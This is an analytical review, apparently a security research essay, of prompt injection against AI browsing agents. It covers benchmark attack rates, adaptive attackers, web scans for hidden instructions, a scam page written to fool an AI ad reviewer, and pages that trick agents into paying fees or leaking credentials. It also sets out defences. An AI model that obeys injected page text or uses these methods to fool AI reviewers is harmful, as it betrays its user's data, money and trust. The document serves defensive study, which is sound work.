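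Most of the successful attacks counted against Fable 5.1 were actually against older models. To prevent misuse, Anthropic's system switches sessions that seem to involve hacking or dangerous biology to an earlier Claude model. This happened in about 16% of attempts, which produced 21 of the 29 successes. On these figures, the attacks worked about one time in six when Opus 4.8 had taken over, but less than 1% of the time when Fable 5.1 handled the session, so the safeguard made these attacks easier.

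Although none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, as many as 2.7% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable. The attempts covered only 110 different scenarios, and ten tries at one scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%.

Anthropic has clearly made progress. In an earlier browser test, it found attack success rates of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with new safeguards, and commented that even 1% was a meaningful risk. The size of the improvement is uncertain because that test used a different attacker with 100 attempts per environment. The September figures also don't cover Anthropic's latest model, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

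In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% for robustness against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If that is the share of attacks the model resisted, about one in 35 succeeded. The score is for the model alone, and a browser such as Atlas may add its own protections. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had admitted the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

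The security company Gray Swan tested Google's models, among others, on a benchmark it developed with the British and American government AI testing bodies. The benchmark contains 1,804 attacks from public competitions and covers coding, using software tools and operating graphical interfaces. Anthropic reports that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, so they are more independent than Anthropic's browser scenarios, but Anthropic chose which results to publish.

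PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on office work rather than browsing. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on the model and says that no other known benchmark has recorded any.

### LayerX and the six products

In June 2026, LayerX demonstrated an attack on six finished products, which *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) identifies as ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Anthropic's Claude extension, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. A hostile page led each agent to the user's private code repository on GitHub, where LayerX had put a harmless file in place of real login credentials. All six agents copied the file's contents and sent them to the attacker, and none flagged this as a violation of its rules.

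LayerX said that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted fix did not work, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the makers of the other three products did not respond. LayerX urged all of them to require user confirmation before an agent reads from a logged-in account.

LayerX's demonstration succeeded on all six products, which proves that one method could work on each. It doesn't establish a 100% attack success rate, because it didn't measure how often the method would work on ordinary users. LayerX also controlled the whole hostile page, which is more control than an advertiser or commenter has.

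Anthropic's 0% result in September does not contradict LayerX's, because it involved a later model, different attacks and Anthropic's strongest safeguards. But it does not guarantee protection against new attack methods.

### Attackers who adapt

If a model resists 999 of 1,000 known attacks, its attack success rate on a fixed test of those attacks is 0.1%. But an attacker who tries all 1,000 will find the one that works and use only that one, so victims may face a rate closer to 100%. The attacker can do this in private by installing the same agentic browser that the victims use. Developers can also train models against known attacks, so results on an old test can improve without the model becoming much better at resisting new ones.

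The Decoder reported that attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark had success rates after 15 attempts of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. By September, after an update added 670 attacks to the reported results, the rates were 4.8% and 6.5%. The later tests also let older Claude models answer some requests, but Anthropic found that this did not weaken resistance on the benchmark, so the new attacks and scenarios more likely explain the increase.

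A stronger attacker made a much bigger difference in coding tests, where Gray Swan used an automated system that learns to write injections. Anthropic reports that an older version of the system succeeded in 2.7% of attempts against Opus 5, while a version with longer and more varied training succeeded in 91% of attempts at the same 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detector on, the older version succeeded in 0.4% of attempts and the newer one in 18%. Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1 against the older version but worse against the newer one.

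Anthropic regards the newer test as very generous to the attacker, which trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know what the user has asked for, and repeated attempts make it more likely that someone will notice them. These are good reasons to expect lower success rates outside the laboratory, but they are weaker when the attack targets a common task, such as summarising a page, because anyone can practise that beforehand.

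Gray Swan trained both versions against earlier Claude models and did not let them adapt to the models under test, so a determined attacker might exceed even the 91%.

### Why the rates can't be compared

The attack success rate is a fraction, and each test defines both parts of it differently.

| Test | What the attacker controlled | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AdInject*, 2025 | One ad without code | A click on the ad | 22 to 96% |
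| Shapira and colleagues, 2025 | Content on a page the agent reads | One of nine harmful actions | 80 to 100% |
| LayerX, June 2026 | A whole web page | Credentials sent to the attacker | 6 of 6 products |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Hostile content in 110 scenarios | The action the attacker wanted | 0 to 6% |

Better models explain only part of the change in this table from agents almost always failing to almost never failing. The attacks also had different goals, and getting an agent to click is much easier than stealing a password. In addition, *AdInject* tested simple research agents without the protections of a commercial product.

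Even a single experiment can produce more than one success rate. Anthropic's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts but in 9.1% of scenarios. Buyers can use the first figure to judge how often a given attack works and the second to judge how many kinds of task are vulnerable.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the task. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test. When the model worked through a graphical interface, an attacker's first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases. Opus 4.6 therefore has no single attack success rate to compare with another model's.

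Better comparisons would change only one factor at a time. Salbego (2026) proposes such a method in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*. It uses adaptive attacks and is drawn from a study of 14 models.

### What a 1% rate could mean

Even a low success rate can matter when an agent reads many pages. If each exposure to hostile content has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent, the chance that at least one of 100 exposures succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At the same rate, an ad shown once to each of a million agents would hijack about 10,000 of them.

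The 63% figure assumes that exposures are independent, meaning that resisting one attack makes an agent no more likely to resist the next, but experiments suggest otherwise. The Decoder reports that in Gray Swan's tests, 4.7% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, 100 independent attempts would have succeeded at least once about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%, which matches the example only by coincidence. In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, independent attempts would have succeeded at least once in about 26 of the 110 scenarios, but attacks succeeded in only ten. Some attacks work repeatedly on a given task and others hardly ever do, so 100 exposures to similar attacks are less dangerous than the formula implies.

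The figure of 10,000 is an average, so it holds whether or not the agents fail independently. But the actual number can be much further from that average if they tend to fail together. If a million agents each had a separate 1% chance of failing, the total would almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300. In practice, many of them would run the same model and see the same ad. In the extreme case, an ad would have a 1% chance of hijacking all million agents and a 99% chance of hijacking none, which still averages 10,000.

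An attacker who tests ads in advance would use one that works, so the average success rate over many attacks could be much too low an estimate. It could also be too high, because the ad network or the agent's developer might stop the campaign after the first victims complain. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can change the model for every user at once.

Both calculations also assume that the agent reads the hostile content. Anthropic chose its scenarios so that the model would always encounter the attack. On the real web, an ad blocker or a rule that withholds frames from other sites might keep an ad away from the agent, and most people who load the page may not be using an agent. At $2 per thousand displays, a million displays cost $2,000. If only one in 100 went to an agent, a 1% success rate would give the attacker about 100 hijacked agents, at $20 each. Whether that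 is worth paying depends on what those agents can access.

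## Hidden instructions found on the live web

How much a 1% success rate matters depends on how often agents encounter hostile text outside the laboratory. Since late 2025, several teams have searched the public web for such text. They found thousands of pages with instructions for AI systems, but many of these instructions seem to be jokes or attempts to keep AI systems away from the site. The teams found far fewer signs of serious crime.

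### Searching 1.2 billion addresses

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a search of 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. A host is a named server such as sport.news.example, so one site can have several. The researchers downloaded the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly saves billions of pages, and used about half of its October 2025 snapshot.

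The researchers searched for fixed phrases because having a language model read that much text would have cost too much. They collected known wordings, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, and swapped in alternative words until they had 3,963 phrases. These produced 27,860 matches on 999 hosts. Many matches were innocent, such as those in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers grouped similar matches and checked whether the text was meant as an instruction to an AI system. They confirmed 12,075 cases on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts.

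The team also used Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected machines and can find servers that no website links to. This brought the total to 15,387 cases on 2,042 hosts. The researchers searched these services only for machines that matched their phrases, so only the 285 Common Crawl hosts can be used to estimate how common injections are.

Much of the text was copied or lightly adapted. The researchers grouped wordings that differed only in details, such as a number or a topic, into templates, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of the cases. One template, an instruction for the AI to repeat a fixed piece of text forever, appeared on 1,018 hosts, half of the total. Those hosts probably share an operator or some software.

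### Mostly the sites' own text

Site operators were responsible for 80.6% of the Common Crawl cases. They put more than half of these in HTTP headers, which a server sends with a page but the browser doesn't display. Another 17.6% came from people who publish on someone else's platform, such as employers on a job site, and 1.8% came from visitors who posted content such as comments.

Operators' injections were on 179 hosts, platform contributors' on 25 and visitors' on 81. Visitors wrote very few of the injections but accounted for 28% of the affected hosts. An operator can add the same line to every page at once, while a commenter usually adds one comment at a time.

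The researchers also sorted all 15,387 cases by apparent aim. The numbers add up to more than the total because a case could have several aims.

| Apparent aim | Cases | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal data or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
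| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal secrets | 13 | 10 |

Khodayari and his co-authors class disruption as offensive and the next two aims as defensive, but the two classes are hard to separate. Given the host counts in the table and the total of 2,042 hosts, at least 1,617 must have had both disruptive text and text meant to prevent reuse. One site owner wanted AI systems to print the word "cabbage" five million times, which is a nuisance to whoever runs the AI but no threat to its user. Some employers ask AI systems to include a telltale phrase in job applications to spot applicants who did not write their own.

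About 87% of the injections were invisible to an ordinary visitor. Some were in headers or in comments in the page's code, and others were in text the same colour as the background. Hiding text is not good evidence of bad intent, because a thief and an employer who wants to catch bots without confusing people both have reason to keep human visitors from seeing it.

The text also tended to stay up. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Infected ads in 2007 were much shorter-lived, but ad networks had a reason to remove them, while a site operator has little reason to remove text that is working as intended.

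A newer scan suggests that most text written for AI systems isn't hostile. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined the headers of 217 million page responses from September 2026 for the security company Signals Corps. She found 7,959 sites with headers meant for AI. Almost all of these only pointed agents to another resource, such as a guide to the site. Thirty sites attempted an injection, and 22 of those were pranks. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* reports injections in "a few" of 584,107 llms.txt files, which sites publish to help AI systems use their content.

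### How often models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injected text worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained it. They chose 100 different injections and gave each model every page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's complete response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The models followed the injected text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%.

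Small models reading plain text obeyed hidden instructions most often, 8% of the time. Across all models, the rate was 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with HTML or a snapshot, and 0.2% with the complete response. The researchers think structure helps because the model can see that an instruction was in a code comment or an invisible part of the page. In plain text, the same instruction looks like another sentence of the article.

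The lowest rates are partly misleading, however, because HTML and complete responses were often too long for the models, which failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% and 25.8% of those runs, respectively. Few runs with plain text or snapshots failed, so those formats give a better comparison. The models still obeyed instructions in plain text more than three times as often as those in snapshots. This matters because some browsing agents extract a page's text and discard the rest.

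Recognising an injection did not always prevent it from working. In six runs, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

These rates are far below many of those in laboratory experiments, where researchers wrote the attacks to succeed. Printing random numbers instead of a summary is an obvious failure, and developers have had years to train models against such requests. The models in this test also couldn't click, buy or send anything. The 1.6% is therefore better evidence of the quality of the injections now online than of how a browsing agent would fare against a skilled attacker.

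### Google's search and the 32% rise

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its findings in April 2026. Its researchers looked for common phrases, had Gemini judge whether each one seemed out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to get businesses recommended, requests to add useful context to summaries, and text meant to keep AI systems away. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finished loading.

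A few injections were designed to steal data, and others to delete files from the user's computer. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. A rise of unknown size over three months is thin evidence that the open web is "slowly but surely filling up" with traps for agents, as Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes it. That article covers both this study and one by the security company Forcepoint.

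Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. Agents are more valuable targets now that they can carry out harmful actions more reliably, and attackers can use AI to reduce their costs.

### A scam page written for an ad reviewer

The case closest to malvertising targeted an AI ad reviewer rather than a browsing agent. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, describes a scam page that Unit 42 had reported in December 2025. The page advertised "military" glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It also contained 24 injection attempts meant to convince the reviewer that the ad had already passed its checks and should be approved.

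This advertiser left the scam in view rather than cloaking it, and tried to make the reviewer approve it anyway. The intended victims were the people who would have seen the ad after it passed review. As ad networks use language models for more of their vetting, prompt injection could again expose people to ordinary malvertising, even if they have never used a browsing agent.

There is no evidence yet that hidden text in an ad has fooled an AI ad reviewer. Unit 42 calls its case the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review in a heading, but says it knows of no confirmed success against a working ad-checking system. It also doesn't name an ad network that received the ad. Hidden text takes almost no effort to add, so scammers might use it even if it rarely works.

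In Unit 42's data, 28.6% of the aims were irrelevant output, 14.2% were data destruction, and 9.5% were getting past AI moderation. Unit 42 gives no total, so these shares can't be converted into page counts. It also rates severity by the action instructed, so a hidden line telling an AI to delete its database counts as critical even if no agent that reads the page has a database or would obey.

### Pages that ask agents for money

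One page in Unit 42's collection was written to get a donation, another a paid subscription and a third $5,000 through PayPal. In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported a more elaborate scheme.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a page that posed as the documentation for a Python code library. The attackers filled the page with keywords to push it up the search results. They used hidden text to tell agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, payable by card or in cryptocurrency. Human visitors saw a similar demand. The attackers' GitHub account linked to ten such sites, including one selling running shoes that is also on Unit 42's list.

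Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. The agent paid with four of them: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Llama. People who let an agent pay without approval would be most at risk from a page with hidden instructions.

A second site impersonated DeBank, a tool for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. No model accepted the fake when it could compare the two sites. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake in one test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another. A reliable reference seems to have helped more than a model's ability to spot a fake, although the test covered only one site.

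Zscaler saw agents make payments only in its own sandbox, though it wrote that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". The attackers' cryptocurrency wallet had received real money, but SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that none of it came in the small amount the page requested. Zscaler thinks the attackers may have used the wallet in earlier attacks. The wallet's records don't rule out losses, because card payments would not appear there. A Zscaler researcher told SC Media that the attackers might be asking for so little to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. Victims could also easily overlook a $3 charge.

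OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that the two campaigns caused financial losses. An AI system generated the entry's summary, and Zscaler's report does not support that claim.

None of these studies confirms that a page on the live web caused an agent to lose its user's money or data. None documents hostile text reaching a browsing agent through an ad network either; the attackers Zscaler described used search results instead.

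### Why 0.001% and 0.6% aren't comparable

Khodayari and colleagues searched 24.8 million hosts and found injections on 285, about 0.001%, or one in 87,000. Provos and colleagues found that 0.6% of top search results in 2007 were on sites that had been malicious at some point. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that drive-by downloads were about 500 times as common then as injections were in October 2025.

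But the older percentage covers popular addresses over ten months, while the newer one comes from a single snapshot that gives every host equal weight, including millions that hardly anyone visits. These differences make the ratio an unreliable measure of how much danger a visitor faced.

Comparing pages is somewhat fairer. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, or about 0.0008%. In their first study, Provos and colleagues found about 450,000 pages that installed malware among several billion. If "several billion" means five billion, the malware rate was 0.009%, only about 11 times the injection rate.

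Even then, the two studies counted different things. The 2007 study counted pages that installed malware on a test computer. In 2025, a page only had to contain hidden instructions, whether or not any model would obey them, so the request for five million cabbages counted as much as an attempted theft. If researchers could count only working attacks on agents, the gap would probably be much wider than elevenfold, at least among the pages these methods can find.

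### What the searches would have missed

Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their cases tried to override the model's task directly, but they had searched for known phrases, mostly ones that do this. A comment that recommends an expensive brand of flour to a shopping agent would not have matched. The search could also miss injections in other languages and could not detect words inside images, which an agent that uses screenshots might read.

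Stored crawls are a poor place to look for hostile ads. Common Crawl saves what the server sends without running the page's scripts, but an ad usually arrives only after a script has offered the slot for auction. For a typical news page, the archive would contain the code that requests an ad but not the ad itself. The lack of hostile ads in these studies is therefore almost no evidence that ad networks are free of them. A stored crawl could also miss some of the hidden text on the scam page for glasses, because a script assembled it after the page loaded.

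Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, where an agent with access to its user's accounts would read messages from strangers.

Cloaking could hide still more, because a site that recognises Common Crawl's crawler can send it a harmless page and save the hostile one for agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified it as one. These sites already had the information they would need to change their content for bots, though this doesn't mean that they did so.

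Google's 2007 system could discover attacks that nobody had described, because it opened pages in a real browser and watched what happened to the computer. A similar search for injections would load live pages with their ads, let an agent with fake accounts read them, and record anything it did outside its task. Zscaler did something like this, but only with sites it already suspected. Running an agent on every page would cost far more than matching phrases. Researchers would therefore first have to pick out suspicious pages, which would again require some idea of what hostile text looks like.

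## Which parts of the comparison between browsers and agents hold

Researchers have found few serious attacks on browsing agents on the live web, so expectations about such attacks rest largely on comparisons with older technology. Security writers have compared agents to early browsers, Windows 95, databases and people who fall for scams, and each comparison suggests different defences.

### The case that history is repeating

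Trail of Bits writes that with agents in browsers, "we're essentially starting the security journey over again". People already used their browsers for banking and medical records, and companies quickly added agents that had the same access but lacked the isolation that browser makers had spent years building for websites. Trail of Bits would rather extend the same-origin policy than invent something new, because developers already understand it and it has worked before.

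*Agentic Browser Security*, a review of 2025 by the security company Wiz, also suggests that the industry is "likely reliving a familiar cycle in browser security history". TechRadar's *The security debt of browsing AI agents* argues that the web was built with convenience ahead of security and still has security problems as a result.

The most detailed version is Second Thoughts' essay *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security*. On Windows 95, any program could change any data on the computer. Developers relied on this, so Microsoft could not restrict it without breaking thousands of programs. Microsoft and antivirus companies instead blocked one virus technique at a time. When antivirus programs began looking for files that had grown longer, for example, the Chernobyl virus hid in unused space inside files. Moving users to a different operating system, Windows NT, took Microsoft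 until the 2000s.

This account fits the evidence on browsers and agents fairly well. Chrome had been out for about ten years before site isolation reached all its desktop users, and the 2026 audits found agents that could read and act across sites with little to stop them.

But AI agents could repeat the security problems of Windows 95 without a similar solution being available. In 1995, computer scientists already knew how to design a secure operating system, and Microsoft had to get everyone to switch to one. According to Second Thoughts, nobody knows how to make AI agents secure, even in principle, without seriously restricting what they can do.

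### Why SQL injection had a cure

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), is the best-known argument against treating prompt injection as an old problem. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the centre.

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types text into a website, the website pastes it into a command, and the database runs it as part of that command. A website can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

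David C argues that a language model has no equivalent fix, because marking text as data or training the model to ignore commands in it only makes an injection less likely to work. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He advises limiting the damage a successful injection can do, and not using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

Experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) support him. Models receive labels that show which text came from the user and which from a tool, such as a web page. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activity, whether the model was treating a passage as the user's text or a tool's. The training passages were identical except for their labels, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. But when a passage's label and style disagreed,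 the classifiers' answers mostly matched the style. Text that sounded like a user's produced internal activity like that for real user text, even when its label marked it as coming from a tool.

This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate was 2% where the measured confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The model distinguishes its user from a web page largely by style, which an attacker can imitate.

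In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan compare the model to a drive-through restaurant worker, who would not hand over the contents of the cash drawer just because a customer's order included them. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) quotes their conclusion that resistance to prompt injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

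Some recent results look better than that conclusion suggests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic checks on. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, describes a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to make an email assistant reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the model that attackers eventually hijacked in 78.6% of cases when it worked through a graphical interface. A model without a firm line can still resist most attacks, but its record on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

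### A better comparison than SQL

Browsers may be a closer match to agents than databases are. Chrome's developers never managed to eliminate its flaws, so they built the sandbox and site isolation to limit the damage. David C recommends much the same for agents. His argument gives reason to doubt that prompt injection will be eliminated, but it is compatible with using browsers' containment methods for agents.

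The comparison is still imperfect because a patch normally removes the browser flaw it addresses, while retraining a model only makes a particular injection less likely to work.

David C also expects part of the history of SQL injection to repeat. The attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults made the attacks rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

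Another objection is that an agent often has a good reason to read a user's private pages on one site while working on another, as in the earlier shopping task. The same-origin policy can be strict because scripts seldom have such a reason. But Parker describes a hijacked agent with unrestricted access to sites as effectively a bypass of site isolation. The principle of separating sites still applies to agents, but someone now has to decide which cross-site access to allow.

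### Are agents more like scam victims?

OpenAI prefers to compare prompt injection to fraud. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, much like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) develops the idea and reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering (manipulating people) more than blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions.

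OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, and training won't prevent every mistake, so the employer also caps the refunds the worker can give.

The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison between prompt injection and scams misleading. It argues that people can learn to recognise scams, which exploit human weaknesses such as inattention, while prompt injection exploits a technical flaw that OpenAI has a duty to fix. It says that treating the two as alike shifts responsibility to users.

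The Decoder is right that only the developer can change the model. But it overstates how well people learn from scams, since users who had learned to distrust fake antivirus warnings went on to install fake Flash updates. OpenAI's comparison also covers attacks that the SQL comparison misses. For example, a comment that falsely calls an expensive flour the only safe brand contains no command that a model could mistake for its user's, so perfectly separating instructions from data would not stop the attack.

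OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, has also drawn a comparison with the computer viruses of the early 2000s, arguing that everyone needs to understand responsible use. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, doubts that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses. He attributes the greater success against viruses on phones to tight limits on what phone software can do. Those limits are a better precedent for agents because they don't depend on anyone recognising an attack.

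### What each defence depended on

Whether an older defence works for agents depends on whether the conditions that made it work still hold.

| Defence | What made it work | Does that hold for agents? | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Web pages rarely need the computer's files | Yes, against hostile code | Whatever the agent can do through the browser |
| Site isolation | Sites rarely need each other's private data | Partly, because many tasks cross sites | Theft within one site or between permitted sites |
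| Fast updates | A patch removes a known flaw | For the browser's code, but not for the model | Reworded injections |
| Blocklists | Many attacks came from recognisably bad addresses | For scam sites, but not for comments on honest sites | New sites, and strangers' text on good ones |
| Ad vetting | Networks could check buyers and scan for malware | For checks on buyers, but less for scans | Misleading text without code |
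| Ad removal | Nobody had to judge whether an ad was hostile | Yes | Comments, articles and ads built into the page |
| Warnings and confirmations | Malware warnings were rare and clear | Only if the agent seldom asks | Approval out of habit |

**Process sandbox.** The operating system enforces a sandbox no matter why a program misbehaves, so agents that run commands on a computer can benefit directly. In August 2026, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, that he said worked 80% of the time despite the agent's automatic checks. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the checks blocked the clean-up. Willison agrees with Rehberger that such agents should run in a sandbox with limited network access and no passwords or keys. However, a browsing agent can do much of its damage on websites,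 and a sandbox around the computer doesn't protect the user's online accounts.

**Site isolation.** A browser can record which site each process belongs to. A model mixes everything it reads, so software outside the model has to track where data came from. Another approach is to restrict what leaves the system. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which it began rolling out to ordinary accounts in June 2026, limits network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, though an injection can still distort the agent's answers. Willison likes the design because it doesn't rely on another AI system to recognise the attack, but he thinks its existence suggests that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against determined data thieves.

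**Fast updates.** Patching works for agents when the rule that failed is written in ordinary code. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepts only certain addresses, so that an injection can't make it send data to an address the attacker chooses. In July 2026 a researcher, Ayush Paul, found that one exception to this rule let him extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception, which closed that route.

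Fixing a model is less certain than patching a browser. OpenAI trained an AI attacker to search for injections that worked on Atlas. In one, an email led the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then retrained the agent and strengthened the safeguards around it. The Decoder reports that the agent now catches this attempt and asks the user what to do, but the retraining doesn't guarantee that it would catch the same request in different words. Developers can therefore benefit more from fast updates if they put more of their defences into code.

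Blocklists and ad vetting both need someone to recognise hostile content. David C is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker has endless ways to reword an instruction. OpenAI says that spotting a well-made injection can be as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to check it. Lists of approved sites are no better. In *AI Injection Attacks*, Lawrence explains that the closest thing Microsoft's blocklist team has to such a list is one of busy sites unlikely to host phishing, malware or technical support scams. That list was never meant to certify every comment on those sites.

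Vetting ads is also difficult because ads are supposed to persuade. An ad that calls one brand of flour the best may break no rules but could still sway a shopping agent. Checks on the advertiser's identity avoid this problem.

### Why people approve dangerous requests

Most people heeded browsers' malware warnings, but confirmation requests from agents may not work nearly as well, judging by Anthropic's August 2026 study of programming agents.

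Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic was measuring. Once per session, the software replaced a permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

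The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. A purchase is also easier to judge than a computer command. But real users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests, which is consistent with many of them approving from habit. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't measure how often users approve harmful ones.

A browser's malware warning identifies a page as dangerous, but users must judge for themselves whether an agent's permission request is dangerous, usually after seeing many harmless ones.

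Human review also added very little to the automatic checks. The testers refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. Willison accepts that the checker is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous actions through.

People do better with some other decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of plans. They may reject many because they want something different rather than because the plan is dangerous, but they evidently read the plans. A browsing agent should probably ask for approval only at a few important steps, such as a payment, and describe those steps in terms the user can judge.

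### One model, many users

An exploit kit had to find a flaw in each visitor's browser or plugins, and an attack on Internet Explorer often didn't work on Firefox. Agents may be more alike than browsers were, because many users share a single model and an injection written for one company's model often works on another's.

The best evidence comes from a competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injection?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The 464 participants tested 13 of 2025's leading models, looking for injections that made an agent do something harmful and, in most scenarios, hid this from the user. They made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

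The researchers then tried a selection of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can defeat the most resistant model may therefore be able to defeat most of the others with the same attacks.

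One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together succeeded on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, although they needed small changes to fit each case.

These figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do in a single attempt. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. They could also reuse ideas that had worked on other models, which may have made attacks seem to transfer between models more easily than they do. All the models are now old.

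Sharing a model also helps defenders. When OpenAI retrained the Atlas agent, it rolled out the new version to every Atlas user without waiting for people to restart their browsers. Willison likes that OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new kinds of attack. This should shorten the time that each attack works, though the first victims would still lose their data.

But fixes don't spread between companies as easily as attacks do. OpenAI's retrained model protects only OpenAI's users. Chrome, Firefox and Safari use Google's Safe Browsing list, and agent developers could benefit from a similar arrangement for injections. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only the British and American government AI institutes received the full set. Restricting the data makes misuse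 harder, but a company may not receive an attack that beat a rival's model and would also work on its own model. Companies can ask the researchers to test a model against the full benchmark, which partly solves this.

### What an agent can do without

A person who visits a news site normally sees its ads, but an agent doesn't have to, as in the design Parker describes for Chrome. This improves on older defences because the user doesn't have to install a blocker or lose part of the page.

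The same difference between what the user and the agent see can help an attacker. Most of the injections found on the live web were invisible to ordinary visitors, so a user watching the page would not have known that the agent was reading them. Sites can also show agents a different page. The page in Paul's demonstration showed its hostile text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude.

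Hiding framed ads from agents could also give advertisers more reason to pay for recommendations inside articles or search results, which a filter for frames would not remove. Some of these recommendations would be honest, but they would be harder for an agent to tell apart from the rest of the page than framed ads are.

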